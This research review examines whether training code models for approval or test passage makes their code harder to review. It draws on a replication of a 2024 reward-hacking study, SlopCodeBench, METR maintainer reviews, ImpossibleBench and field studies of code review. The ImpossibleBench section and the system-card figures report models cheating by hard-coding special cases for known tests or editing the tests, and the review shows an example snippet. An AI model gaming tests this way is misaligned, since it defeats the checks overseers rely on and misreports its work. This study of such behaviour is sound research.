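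The researchers traced this to missing information. The software had cut the stories so heavily that, according to the language model GPT-4o, 86% to 89% of them no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the story. The answering model could do little better than guess, and the reward model could not tell right guesses from wrong ones, so the main way to score higher was to write more persuasive arguments.

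The researchers then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and revised the prompts so that the model reasoned before it answered. In the new setup, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had finished at about 50%, which is chance level.

Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, but one of their own runs counts against this. They kept the new model and prompts but took the information away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the reward hacking did not come back. Changing the model and prompts was therefore enough to remove the reward hacking, even with most of the story missing. The researchers reply that the original result is fragile whichever change removed it. That is a reasonable criticism, but it is different from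 their claim that the missing information was responsible.

The researchers did not test the new model and the new prompts separately, because each run took eight GPUs about three days and their budget was small. They also left out the study with human reviewers and did not repeat the experiment with the second of the two reward models used for question answering.

The replication has little bearing on code. In question answering, the reward model had no access to the facts that made an answer right, whereas in programming the training system ran every program against real tests, and about two thirds of the problem statements fitted within the limit. The code model could therefore learn to solve problems, and its correctness improved when the reward required its programs to pass every test.

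### The reply from the original researchers

The forum version includes a reply from Wen and colleagues that the later ICLR conference version leaves out. On realism, they say that several popular reinforcement learning tools, including trlx, which they used, cut off long texts. They argue that leading AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many other companies can't. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

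They say they deliberately built flaws into the reward to imitate flawed supervision, but never prompted the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. In the programming task, the flaw was a reviewer's limited time to write tests, and the model produced "obfuscated programs" that passed people's tests. They consider this result different enough from the flaw they built in to call it unintended, though they accept that intent is a matter of degree.

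The argument about intent is persuasive for readability, since the reward did not favour tangled code for its own sake. The argument about realism doesn't identify the cause. If many developers cut off long programs, tangled code caused by cut-offs would be a practical problem for them, but it would come from length limits rather than human approval. The word "obfuscated" also implies that the tangling served to get programs past people, and the training reward could not have taught the model that.

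The disagreement is narrower than the critique's title suggests. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and question only how much this study shows about it. Wen and colleagues say it would be worth studying how details such as cut-offs affect the deception of reviewers. The ICLR version of the critique repeats the points about programming but adds no new experiment on code, and nobody appears to have published a replication of the programming half of the study since.

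### Rewards for speed

The 2024 training reward did not depend on how fast a program ran, but some newer systems reward speed. *RLPF* (2026) proposes one such training method and lists others that reward a model for faster assembly code, faster routines for graphics processors or more calculations per second on scientific machines. Speed can conflict with readability because programmers often make code faster by removing structure meant for people or other programs.

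Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, trained models to write fast solutions to programming-competition problems. In their most successful set-up, a program earned the full reward only if it was correct and ranked among the fastest 30% of human solutions, averaged over a set of large inputs. For CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model, the share of programs that were both correct and faster than the median human solution rose from 30.7% under training for correctness alone to 50.4%. Overall correctness on these problems stayed about the same.

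The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that the models trained for speed tended to leave out class wrappers, method dispatch and unused interface structure. A class wrapper packages a solution under a name so that other software can call it, and method dispatch finds the right piece of code for each call. Both take a little time when the program runs. Leaving out wrappers caused problems with tests that call a solution through its wrapper, so the researchers used tests that give a program its input and check what it prints.

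Chambon and colleagues give two reasons for the change. Their training problems accepted programs without wrappers, and they had left examples of following instructions out of the earlier training for at least two of their three models. Training did not reward wrappers, so even a small saving in time was a reason to drop them. The researchers expect that practice in following instructions, or a rule that protects the interface, would prevent the problem in models meant for everyday use.

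This is good evidence that a reward can strip out structure without anyone intending it, but it is weak evidence about readability. The researchers mention the behaviour among their work's limitations and don't report how often it happened. They measured speed and correctness, not how well people could follow the programs. Removing an unused wrapper may even make a short program easier to read.

Other changes in the same models seem more likely to make code harder to follow. The researchers paired programs from CWM trained for speed with programs from CWM trained for correctness alone, and asked another language model to explain why one was faster. In 47% of the 174 pairs it could classify, the speed-trained model's program was faster because it handled input and output more efficiently. In another 34%, the difference came from small adjustments, such as stopping early in special cases or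 building results along the way instead of storing intermediate steps. An early stop adds a branch, and an intermediate step with a clear name often helps a reader. These percentages are rough, because the judging model correctly picked the faster of two programs only 68% of the time.

### How to separate the explanations

A new experiment could vary the output limit and the source of the reward separately. Researchers would train copies of one starting model in four ways, always with complete problem statements. The first would repeat the 2024 reward and its 384-token limit. The second would keep that reward but raise the limit to, say, 2,000 tokens. The third and fourth would keep the higher limit but change the reward, basing it on all the tests in the third and on the verdict of a reviewer who reads the program but can't run it in the fourth. Since training needs many thousands of verdicts,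 that reviewer would have to be a model trained on human readers' judgements.

The table shows whether each explanation alone predicts that wrong programs will become less readable. It splits competing pressure into the length limit and the patchwork that weak tests may encourage.

| Training reward and output limit | Selection | Neglect | Length limit | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two simple tests, 384 tokens | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
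| Two simple tests, 2,000 tokens | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| All tests, 2,000 tokens | No | Yes | No | No |
| Reader's verdict, 2,000 tokens | Yes | Less, if readers penalise tangled code | No | No |

Several causes may contribute at once, so how much readability changes in each run would matter more than whether it changes. For example, if raising the length limit halved the loss of readability, the limit would account for about half of that loss. Another run with cut-off problem statements would show how much the missing text adds to the loss.

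The researchers would also need to measure how the reading reviewer responds to style before training begins. They could take a set of programs, some correct and some wrong, and write a tidy and a tangled version of each that behave identically. The reviewer's approval of each version would give $g$ and $l$, and from them the sign of $G$. If $G$ were negative, selection should make the programs in that run more readable.

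Each version of the training would need several runs, because the neglect explanation predicts that style will vary more between runs than the other explanations do. Chambon and colleagues repeated some of their training and estimated that the correctness score from a single run of their smallest model was uncertain by about plus or minus 1.4 points. Style could vary more than that, since the reward constrains it less.

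Comparing correct and wrong programs would also help identify the cause, because neglect and a length limit should affect both, while selection should mostly affect programs for problems that the model usually fails. Counts of helper functions and branches would not be enough to measure the change in readability, so the researchers could also time how long people take to work out, without running the code, what programs from every run print for a given input.

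## Whether less readable code explains the reviewers' mistakes

Wen and colleagues say that less readable code contributed to the 2024 result. On their account, reviewers who couldn't follow the trained model's programs fell back on tests, which the programs passed. If so, more readable code might have prevented many of the mistaken approvals. But the trained model's programs also handled simple inputs better, and that could mislead reviewers even if the code were clear.

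### Two chances to catch a fault

Suppose reading exposes the fault in a wrong program with probability $r$, and testing exposes it with probability $t$, independently of reading. A reviewer approves the program only if both checks miss the fault:

$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{wrong}) = (1-r)(1-t)$$

The values of $r$ and $t$ below are invented for illustration. They roughly reproduce the experiment's false positive rates, which were 29.6% before training and 47.9% after.

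| Situation | $r$ | $t$ | Wrong programs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.40 | 30% |
| Only reading gets worse | 0.20 | 0.40 | 48% |
| Only testing gets worse | 0.50 | 0.04 | 48% |
| Both get worse | 0.35 | 0.26 | 48% |

A loss of readability could explain all of the rise, about half of it or none, and the totals would be the same. Knowing $r$ and $t$ wouldn't fully settle how much each contributes, because the two chances multiply and the split depends on which is lowered first. When both get worse, lowering $r$ first adds 9 points and lowering $t$ then adds another 9, but lowering $t$ first adds 7 points and leaves 11 for $r$.

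The assumption that reading and testing are independent is also doubtful, because a reviewer who can't follow the code will probably choose worse tests. Tangled code could then cause the entire rise even when both checks get worse. Test results can also affect reading, since a reviewer whose first three tests pass may stop reading the code.

Wen and colleagues say that the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, which limits how much a loss of reading alone could have raised approval. If tests expose a share $t$ of wrong programs and stay equally effective, approval can't rise above $1-t$, even if reviewers stop reading altogether. A loss of reading alone could therefore lift approval to 48% only if tests had exposed no more than 52% of the starting model's wrong programs. If "typically" means 60%, for example, approval could have reached only 40%,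 so the tests must also have become less effective. But "typically" is not a measured rate, and tangled code could have indirectly caused some of the tests' loss of effectiveness.

Also, $r$ can fall without the code becoming less readable. The trained model made fewer of the edge-case errors that reviewers scan for, which removes a clue however clear the rest of the program is.

The reviewers' tests could narrow the range of answers. The share of wrong programs that failed at least one test would estimate $t$, and the share of the remaining programs that reviewers rejected anyway would estimate $r$. A reviewer who spots a fault by reading may write no tests, which would make the estimate of $t$ too low. But two different reviewers judged the two programs for each problem, so a researcher could run one reviewer's tests on the program the other judged. Wen and colleagues report no such count.

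A new experiment could separate the two checks more cleanly. One group of reviewers would read the code without being able to run it, another would run the program without seeing the code, and a third would do both. The fraction of wrong programs approved would give $1-r$ for the first group and $1-t$ for the second. If the third group's fraction differed from $(1-r)(1-t)$, the checks would not be independent.

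### How cyclomatic complexity is computed

The evidence that the trained programs became less readable rests on helper functions, cyclomatic complexity and the reviewers' own explanations. Thomas McCabe introduced cyclomatic complexity in 1976. His method draws a function as a graph, in which each node is a stretch of code that runs from start to finish without a choice and each edge is a possible step from one stretch to another. With $E$ edges and $N$ nodes, the complexity of one function is

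$$M = E - N + 2$$

The graph of `longest_run` has eight edges and seven nodes, so its complexity is 3. Counting its one loop and one condition and adding 1 gives the same answer.

Because every function starts from 1, the score depends on how a programmer divides a program into functions. In the earlier example, merging a helper function of complexity 3 into a main program of complexity 4 gave one body of complexity 6. The merged program is more complex by the average per function, which rises from 3.5 to 6, but slightly simpler by the total, which falls from 7 to 6, though its logic hasn't changed. Wen and colleagues don't specify how they combined the scores of a program's functions.

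Cyclomatic complexity also doesn't account for nesting. A condition inside a loop counts the same as a condition after a loop, although the nested one is usually harder to read. Cognitive Complexity, which the software company SonarSource introduced in 2017, adds a penalty for each level of nesting. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* compares a loop that contains one condition with a choice between three cases. The loop scores 2 and the choice 3 on cyclomatic complexity, leaving out the constant 1 in its formula, while on Cognitive Complexity the loop scores 3 and the choice 1. The trained model's tangled programs nest their loops and conditions, so cyclomatic complexity may understate how hard they are to read.

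### What complexity scores predict

A higher score matters here only if people understand high-scoring code less well. The studies that test this use human-written code, mostly in Java, and none involves a trained code model.

In *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, Peitek, Apel and colleagues had 19 students work out what 16 short programs would print while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The students had up to 60 seconds per program and got 72% of them right. The researchers compared the results with several complexity metrics using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Students made more mistakes on longer programs (tau of −0.46 between length and correctness). The correlation with correctness was −0.45 for vocabulary size and −0.41 for a count of how values depend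 on one another. It was only −0.09 for cyclomatic complexity, which had no correlation with response time or brain activity either.

One 17-line program checks for a hurricane and has a complexity of 7, yet every student got it right, in 21.5 seconds on average. Another program of the same length averages the numbers in an array and has a complexity of 3, but only 47% of students got it right, and they took 49 seconds on average. The hurricane program has many conditions, but readers can skip some of them once they have found the answer.

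However, no program in this study had a complexity above 8. The code-checking tool SonarQube warns only about functions above 10, and the trained model's program for the parallel-lines problem would score 12 because it has eleven branches and loops. Peitek and colleagues acknowledge that complexity might start to matter above the range they tested.

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, used longer code and many more metrics. They took 50 functions of roughly 30 to 70 lines from ten real software systems and showed up to eight of them to each of 63 participants, about 60% of whom were bachelor's students. Participants first said whether they had understood a function. If they said yes, the function disappeared and they answered three questions about it: what a name in it meant, what one of its internal calls did, and why it used some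 outside component.

None of the 121 metrics, which included cyclomatic complexity, predicted understanding well. The strongest correlation with correct answers, a tau of about 0.16 in absolute value, was for how coherent a function's text was, and it ran opposite to what the researchers expected. In 100 pairs of functions, the one with more coherent text would get fewer correct answers in about 58 pairs and more in about 42. Combining metrics in a statistical model raised the correlation to 0.37, but the model's predictions were still off by about one question in three.

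Results depend on what researchers measure. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* pooled ten data sets with about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 pieces of code. Cognitive Complexity correlated at 0.54 with the time people took and at −0.29 with their ratings of how easy the code was. Its correlation with correct answers was only −0.13, and ranged from −0.52 to +0.57 in individual data sets. The researchers suggest that people still get hard code right because they spend longer on it.

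The reviewers in the 2024 experiment could spend little extra time on harder code, because they were already using nine of their ten minutes on the starting model's programs. Difficulty that only slows reviewers in other settings may therefore have made these reviewers less accurate. This is probably the best argument for taking the rise in complexity seriously despite its weak correlations with correctness, though nobody seems to have tested it by varying the time limit.

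The kind of task matters too. The same meta-analysis describes an earlier study of a first-year Java exam. Cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth were significantly related to how well students traced a program's output by hand, but not to how well they explained its purpose. Reviewers need to trace code to check a particular input, and to understand its purpose to notice that a whole case is missing.

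*On the accuracy of code complexity metrics* also measured the mental effort of 27 programmers with electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain waves, and found that popular metrics "fail considerably" to capture the complexity the programmers perceived. In *Can EEG Be Adopted as a Neuroscience Reference*, an experiment with 26 programmers, effort levelled off as the code became more complex. That would fit the reviewers who gave up on following the trained model's logic, but it doesn't show that their effort had levelled off. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* repeated an earlier study of metrics with the same source code and a different group of students, and did not confirm the original results.

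How hard code is to understand depends on the reader. In the data from Scalabrino and colleagues, understanding varied slightly more between developers reading the same function than between functions read by the same developer. Feitelson also suggests in *From Code Complexity Metrics to Program Comprehension* that how individual developers perceive code may matter more than the code's characteristics. The reviewers' written explanations in the 2024 experiment are therefore better evidence of difficulty than the complexity scores, because they come from the people who made the mistakes. However, Wen and colleagues published only a few of these explanations.

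Researchers could also measure the difficulty directly. *NRevisit* (2025) counts how often a programmer's eyes return to each region of the code, and its scores had correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 with mental effort measured by EEG. Researchers could use a cheap eye tracker to test whether reviewers struggle more with one model's programs than another's, without relying on a count of branches.

Length also deserves more attention. *What reviewers call a Long Method is a length* (2026) analysed 3,054 judgements by 26 reviewers looking for overly long functions, a common complaint about style. Length predicted their verdicts better than a measure based on Cognitive Complexity did. Among functions that call no other function in the same code, reviewers called 0.4% of those with up to 10 lines too long, compared with 80% of those with 26 to 50 lines. These judgements of style don't show whether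 reviewers missed faults. But merging helper functions makes function bodies longer, so a reviewer may dislike a merged program for its length while a researcher attributes the difficulty to its branches. The 384-token limit may have had the opposite effect by making whole programs shorter. Wen and colleagues compared helper functions and complexity, but not length.

### Experiments on finding faults

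Understanding a program and finding a fault in it are different tasks, and the first is much better studied. Oliveira and colleagues reviewed experiments that compare different ways of writing equivalent code, which could isolate the effect of readability. They found that 37% of these studies required participants to use only one cognitive skill, and 16.7% relied only on participants' opinions. Few made reading the code part of a larger, realistic task. In the meta-analysis of Cognitive Complexity, only one of the ten data sets came from people looking for bugs. That data set covered 72 professionals and six pieces of C# code, and it supplied times but no count of the bugs they found.

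The code review experiments closest to this question count the defects that reviewers find, but they vary how the code is presented rather than how readable it is. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) compared reviews of a large change with reviews of the same change split into parts. The 28 developers found about as many defects either way, but they raised fewer false alarms when the change was split. The mistakes that increased in 2024 were missed faults, and with so few developers, the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate effect on those.

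A fault's position can affect whether reviewers find it, even when its code stays the same. For *First Come First Served* (2022), researchers planted two unrelated defects in a change to five files, and randomly assigned which defect each participant saw in the first file and which in the last. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) summarises such experiments as showing that reviewers were more likely to find a defect in a file they inspected first. It also describes an experiment with 11 practitioners and students, in which a tool that analyses what a change affects helped participants find more bugs in less time.

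These results make it plausible that readability affects how many faults reviewers miss. If their attention runs out before the fifth file, they should miss more faults in code that takes more attention to read, and if extra information about a change helps them, missing structure should hurt. But the experiments varied file position and tool support, not readability, and none measured how many more faults reviewers miss in tangled code. The claim that unreadable programs caused the mistakes of 2024 therefore still depends mainly on the reviewers' explanations and a few examples.

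### When tidy code misleads

Readable code can also give reviewers false confidence. Scalabrino and colleagues give a four-line example that creates a web client, fetches a cookie, logs it and adds it to a request. The lines are short and the names make sense, so the code would score as readable on every readability metric they discuss. Yet the line that fetches the cookie doesn't show whether the fetch might fail or return nothing, so a developer who doesn't know the library could miss a fault there.

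In their data, participants claimed to understand the function in about 69% of the 444 evaluations. In about 20% of all evaluations, they claimed this but answered fewer than two of the three questions correctly, so nearly three in ten claims of understanding were mistaken by this standard. Some participants may have understood the function and forgotten a detail once the code disappeared, which would make this figure too high.

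In follow-up interviews, five developers read the function that had been most deceptive. Three said they understood it, but when asked to explain it, one of them realised he didn't know why it contained a loop.

The students in the brain-scanner study judged their own understanding much more accurately. The more complex they ranked a program, the more of them tended to get it wrong (tau = −0.77). The difference between the studies may come from the tasks. The students had to work out an exact output, which quickly reveals a gap in understanding, while the developers in the other study only had to decide whether they had understood. If this explains the difference, reviewers who trace an input through the code by hand will notice confusion that they would miss by reading for the general idea.

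The two-channel model can include this risk by splitting $r$ in two. Let $a$ be the chance that a reviewer reads a program closely, and $f$ the chance that close reading exposes the fault, so that $r = af$. Tangled code lowers $f$. Tidy code should raise $f$, but it may lower $a$ if it looks trustworthy. In another invented example, tidying a program raises $f$ from 0.5 to 0.8 but lowers $a$ from 1 to 0.25. Then $r$ drops from 0.5 to 0.2, and with $t$ at 0.4, the share of wrong programs that reviewers approve rises from 30% to 48%, even though the code is easier to follow.

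How far $a$ actually falls is unknown. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed model responses that were assertive, flattering or long-winded. The study of long-winded responses concerned answers to programming questions, and judging those is similar to reviewing code but not the same.

Evidence from working programmers is mostly about how much they review, not how they react to polished code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads about code review. Some practitioners warn that developers are ceasing to build the understanding that review used to require. Because these are opinions, and language models did much of the sorting, the findings are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for measuring what reviewers do.

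Agarwal and colleagues also looked at pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen towards the rate for human-written ones, which was about 14%. The researchers contrast this with another study, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both could be true, because more agent-written changes might get a review while each review becomes more cursory. Estimating $a$ requires comparing tidy changes with untidy ones, and neither trend separates the two.

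Tidy code could mislead reviewers through its names and comments. Scalabrino and colleagues interviewed five developers, all of whom mentioned the quality of names as a factor in understanding code. Four also mentioned comments. One developer relied heavily on names to understand the hardest function, but two others found some of that function's names potentially misleading. The researchers didn't plant false names or comments to see how many readers would believe them.

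Suppose the line in `longest_run` that updates `best` carried the false comment "also covers a run at the end of the text". The program would look better documented, and a reviewer who was starting to wonder about the last run might take the question as settled. A model reviewer that reads the code without running it could make the same mistake. Testing the function on "abbb" would still reveal the bug, because the result would be 1 instead of 3.

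## What is known about the code of later models

The model in the 2024 experiment was small, and programmers now use much stronger ones that write and edit whole projects. Research from 2025 and 2026 bears on whether these models' code is harder to review, whether the models fit the code to the tests they can see, and whether reviewers miss more faults in it. The answers can differ for the same model, because a program that returns a memorised answer to one test may still be easy to read.

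Most of this research compares finished models with each other or with human programmers, so it can't show what made the models' code hard to read. Finished models differ in the text they learned from, their default instructions and the tools they run in, and a model may have written tangled code before any reinforcement learning. To show that training for approval made the code harder to read, researchers need to compare the same model before and after that training, as Wen and colleagues did.

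### Tangled code after repeated edits

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 36 programming tasks that grow over a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the model reads what the program should now do and extends the code it wrote earlier. It doesn't see its earlier conversation, and it has to build on its early design even if that design was awkward. In one task, the model first writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds other programming languages, pattern matching and automatic corrections. The model can't see the tests, and the descriptions cover only the program's outward behaviour, so the model decides how to divide the code into functions.

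The researchers measured how far a program's complexity is concentrated in a few large functions, which they call structural erosion. If function $f$ has cyclomatic complexity $M_f$ and $L_f$ lines, then

$$\text{mass}(f) = M_f\sqrt{L_f}, \qquad \text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{M_f > 10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{mass}(f)}$$

Suppose a program has one 36-line function of complexity 12 and four 9-line helper functions of complexity 3. The large function has a mass of 72 and each helper has a mass of 9, so erosion is 72/108, or about 0.67. If a programmer splits the large function into three with complexities of 5, 5 and 4, erosion falls to 0, although the program makes the same decisions. The measure therefore depends heavily on the use of helper functions, which also became rarer in the 2024 experiment.

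A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. The table gives both measures for several models, along with the share of stages at which the program passed every test, including those from earlier stages.

| Source of the code | Stages passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
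| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid wasteful code | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 473 open-source repositories | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Newer models did not consistently write messier code. OpenAI's models became tidier, while erosion in Anthropic's Opus models rose from 0.70 to 0.76. That rise is small compared with the variation between stages, which had a standard deviation of about 0.2. Orlanski and colleagues ran each model in its own developer's tool, so the differences may come partly from the tools.

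The code usually got worse as a task progressed. Erosion rose in 77% of runs, and the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It ended up handling seven command-line options with seven near-identical pairs of branches, where a programmer could have written one helper function.

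By the last stage, the complexity of a program's most complex function averaged 69, far above the range that Peitek and colleagues tested on readers.

Human programmers' projects were tidier. Erosion averaged 0.34 in the open-source repositories, half the agents' overall average of 0.68, and hardly depended on a project's popularity. The comparison of verbosity is less fair, because the researchers based the patterns they used to measure it partly on wasteful code that agents write. They also report that erosion grew about five times faster in the agents' programs than in the repositories' histories, but each stage adds a whole feature to a young program, while a recorded change to a repository may touch only a few lines of a large one.

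An instruction to avoid wasteful code cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, so the model can evidently write tidier code than it does by default. This fits the idea that developers neglect readability in training, but Orlanski and colleagues tested no model before its reinforcement learning, and no human reviewers judged the programs. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 passed all the tests at 18 stages instead of 29, and its code still deteriorated as the task went on.

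### Code that passes tests but not review

Other studies had people judge the code. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers to review fixes that five models had written. The fixes were for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. The maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, worked on three of those projects.

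The maintainers reviewed 296 of the models' fixes, of which 265 had passed the automatic tests. They also reviewed 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each fix. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human fixes, which shows how much these decisions vary, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' fixes that passed the tests.

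Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, such as that the fix didn't solve the problem, broke other code or was of poor quality. Poor quality included verbose code and code that ignored the project's conventions. A maintainer can understand a fix and still reject it on those grounds, so METR's figures don't measure readability alone.

Quality did not decline steadily as models improved. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 wrote more fixes whose only reported problem was quality, because fewer of its fixes failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than Anthropic's models. The newest of the five models came out in 2025, and developers have since released several stronger ones.

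The fixes that maintainers rejected did not evade review, and some of the rejections show maintainers catching faults that the tests missed. The changes were probably easier to check than most, since the human fixes averaged about 17 lines. But METR had no stricter check for the fixes that maintainers accepted, so the study gives no false positive rate. The maintainers also lacked their projects' usual automatic checks, and the models could not revise a fix after criticism, as a human programmer normally would.

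METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a smaller trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but METR's staff examined 15 submissions and judged none of them ready to merge into the project. Two of the four that had passed the tests, and seven of the eleven that had failed, were hard to read, brittle or otherwise of poor quality.

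With so few cases, METR can say only that passing the tests was not strongly related to quality. If that holds more widely, a training reward based on tests does little to encourage readable code. That would again fit neglect, but both of METR's studies used finished models, and neither compared a model with a version from before its training.

### Fitting code to the tests

In 2024, the trained model's wrong programs often passed simple tests the model had never seen. Later models usually work as agents that can open the tests, so they have a more direct way to pass them.

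Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured this by making tests contradict the task description. Suppose the task is still to find the longest run of identical letters, but a test now demands 4 for "abbb". A correct program returns 3 and fails. One extra line that returns 4 for exactly that input lets the program pass:

```python
if text == "abbb":
    return 4
```

The researchers made one version of each task by changing a single expected answer in the tests, and another by adding a test that contradicts an existing one. To exclude faulty bug-fixing tasks, they checked that neither the original fix nor an empty one passed. They told each model not to change the tests, and to follow the task description if the tests conflicted with it. A model can therefore pass only by breaking the instructions, so the pass rate directly measures what the researchers call cheating.

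GPT-5 passed 76% of the bug-fixing tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the short programming puzzles with one changed answer. OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases like the one above when a single answer had changed, while Anthropic's mostly edited the tests.

These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time under two loosely worded prompts, but 1% of the time when instructed to stop and report faulty tests. One of the loose prompts included an instruction to pass all the tests, so some of this "cheating" was the model trying to follow an impossible instruction. In the bug-fixing tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to hand the problem to a person cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%.

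When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero. METR's 2025 trial also hid its tests, and its staff found no special cases in the submissions. A model rarely sees the inputs a human reviewer will try, so it usually can't write special cases for them. But it can still write a program that works only on simple inputs, as the 2024 model did.

A special case for a known test is often easy to spot by reading the code. A reviewer who reads the program above will see that "abbb" gets its own answer, which rerunning the project's tests would not reveal because they all pass. The trick is harder to find in larger projects. Language models acting as monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on puzzles but only 42–65% on the bug-fixing tasks. These rates give some idea of how well model reviewers might do, but Zhong and colleagues did not measure how many cases human reviewers would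 miss.

Developers report similar tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) covers reward hacking on impossible coding tasks, though the company later corrected some of the figures. The card defines hard-coding as writing a solution that directly outputs the expected values, and special-casing as writing one that is not general enough (quoted in a forum post by Taucher, 2025). The second definition is broad enough to include the 2024 program that answered "Yes" for any three points.

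More recent figures are lower, but they come from a different set of problems, so they aren't comparable with those of Zhong and colleagues. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model hacked 37.5% of Anthropic's impossible coding problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45%. With an instruction not to hack, the rates were 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. The summary doesn't separate special-casing from other tricks.

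Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no cases of "oversight evasion". The card lists oversight evasion alongside malicious actions and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Code that gets past reviewers because it is confusing, or because it handles every simple input, would not necessarily count as oversight evasion.

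Like the studies of readability, *ImpossibleBench* compares finished models. Anthropic's newer models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more capable models generally cheated more, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of training models to pass tests. To measure that effect, researchers would have to run the same impossible tasks on a model before and after its reinforcement learning.

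### Review when the volume doubles

Reviewers may miss more faults when they have more code to check, even if the code is no harder to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

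The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of this increase came from changes across the whole company. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI tools had raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests, so reviewers gave many more of them. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

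The pull requests labelled as AI-written were also larger, with a median of 66 changed lines compared with 41 for the rest. After adjusting for size, author and month, He and colleagues found that the labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging and drew about 9% more human comments, but went through no more rounds of revision than the rest. The code may have been harder to judge, but reviewers may also have been busier or more suspicious of the label. The comparison is between pull requests from the same month, so the extra comments are consistent with the decline over time in attention to all pull requests.

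Studies of open-source projects have found mixed results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from agents were merged faster on average than those from people, although pull requests from four of the five agents also drew more comments. The faster merging may be because agents get easier tasks. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI help received no explicit review before projects closed them.

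Agarwal and colleagues found that skipping review was uncommon in the typical project. Projects that did skip it seemed to decide based on the risk of the change. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. For human pull requests, the share merged without review ranged only from 8% to 14%.

A few prolific contributors can also distort such averages. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. The human review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI use than for others, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines fell over the period studied, which suggests that reviewers paid less attention to each line.

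All these field studies describe how much code reviewers look at, which is only one of the things that affect how many faults they miss. A reviewer may read every line and approve without a comment, or comment on style and miss a fault in the logic.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

He and his colleagues looked for signs of lower quality in code after it was merged. One sign is a revert, a pull request that undoes an earlier one. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and developers' own share of reverts did not rise when they started using AI. The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted from 91% to 85%. They take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out hidden downsides.

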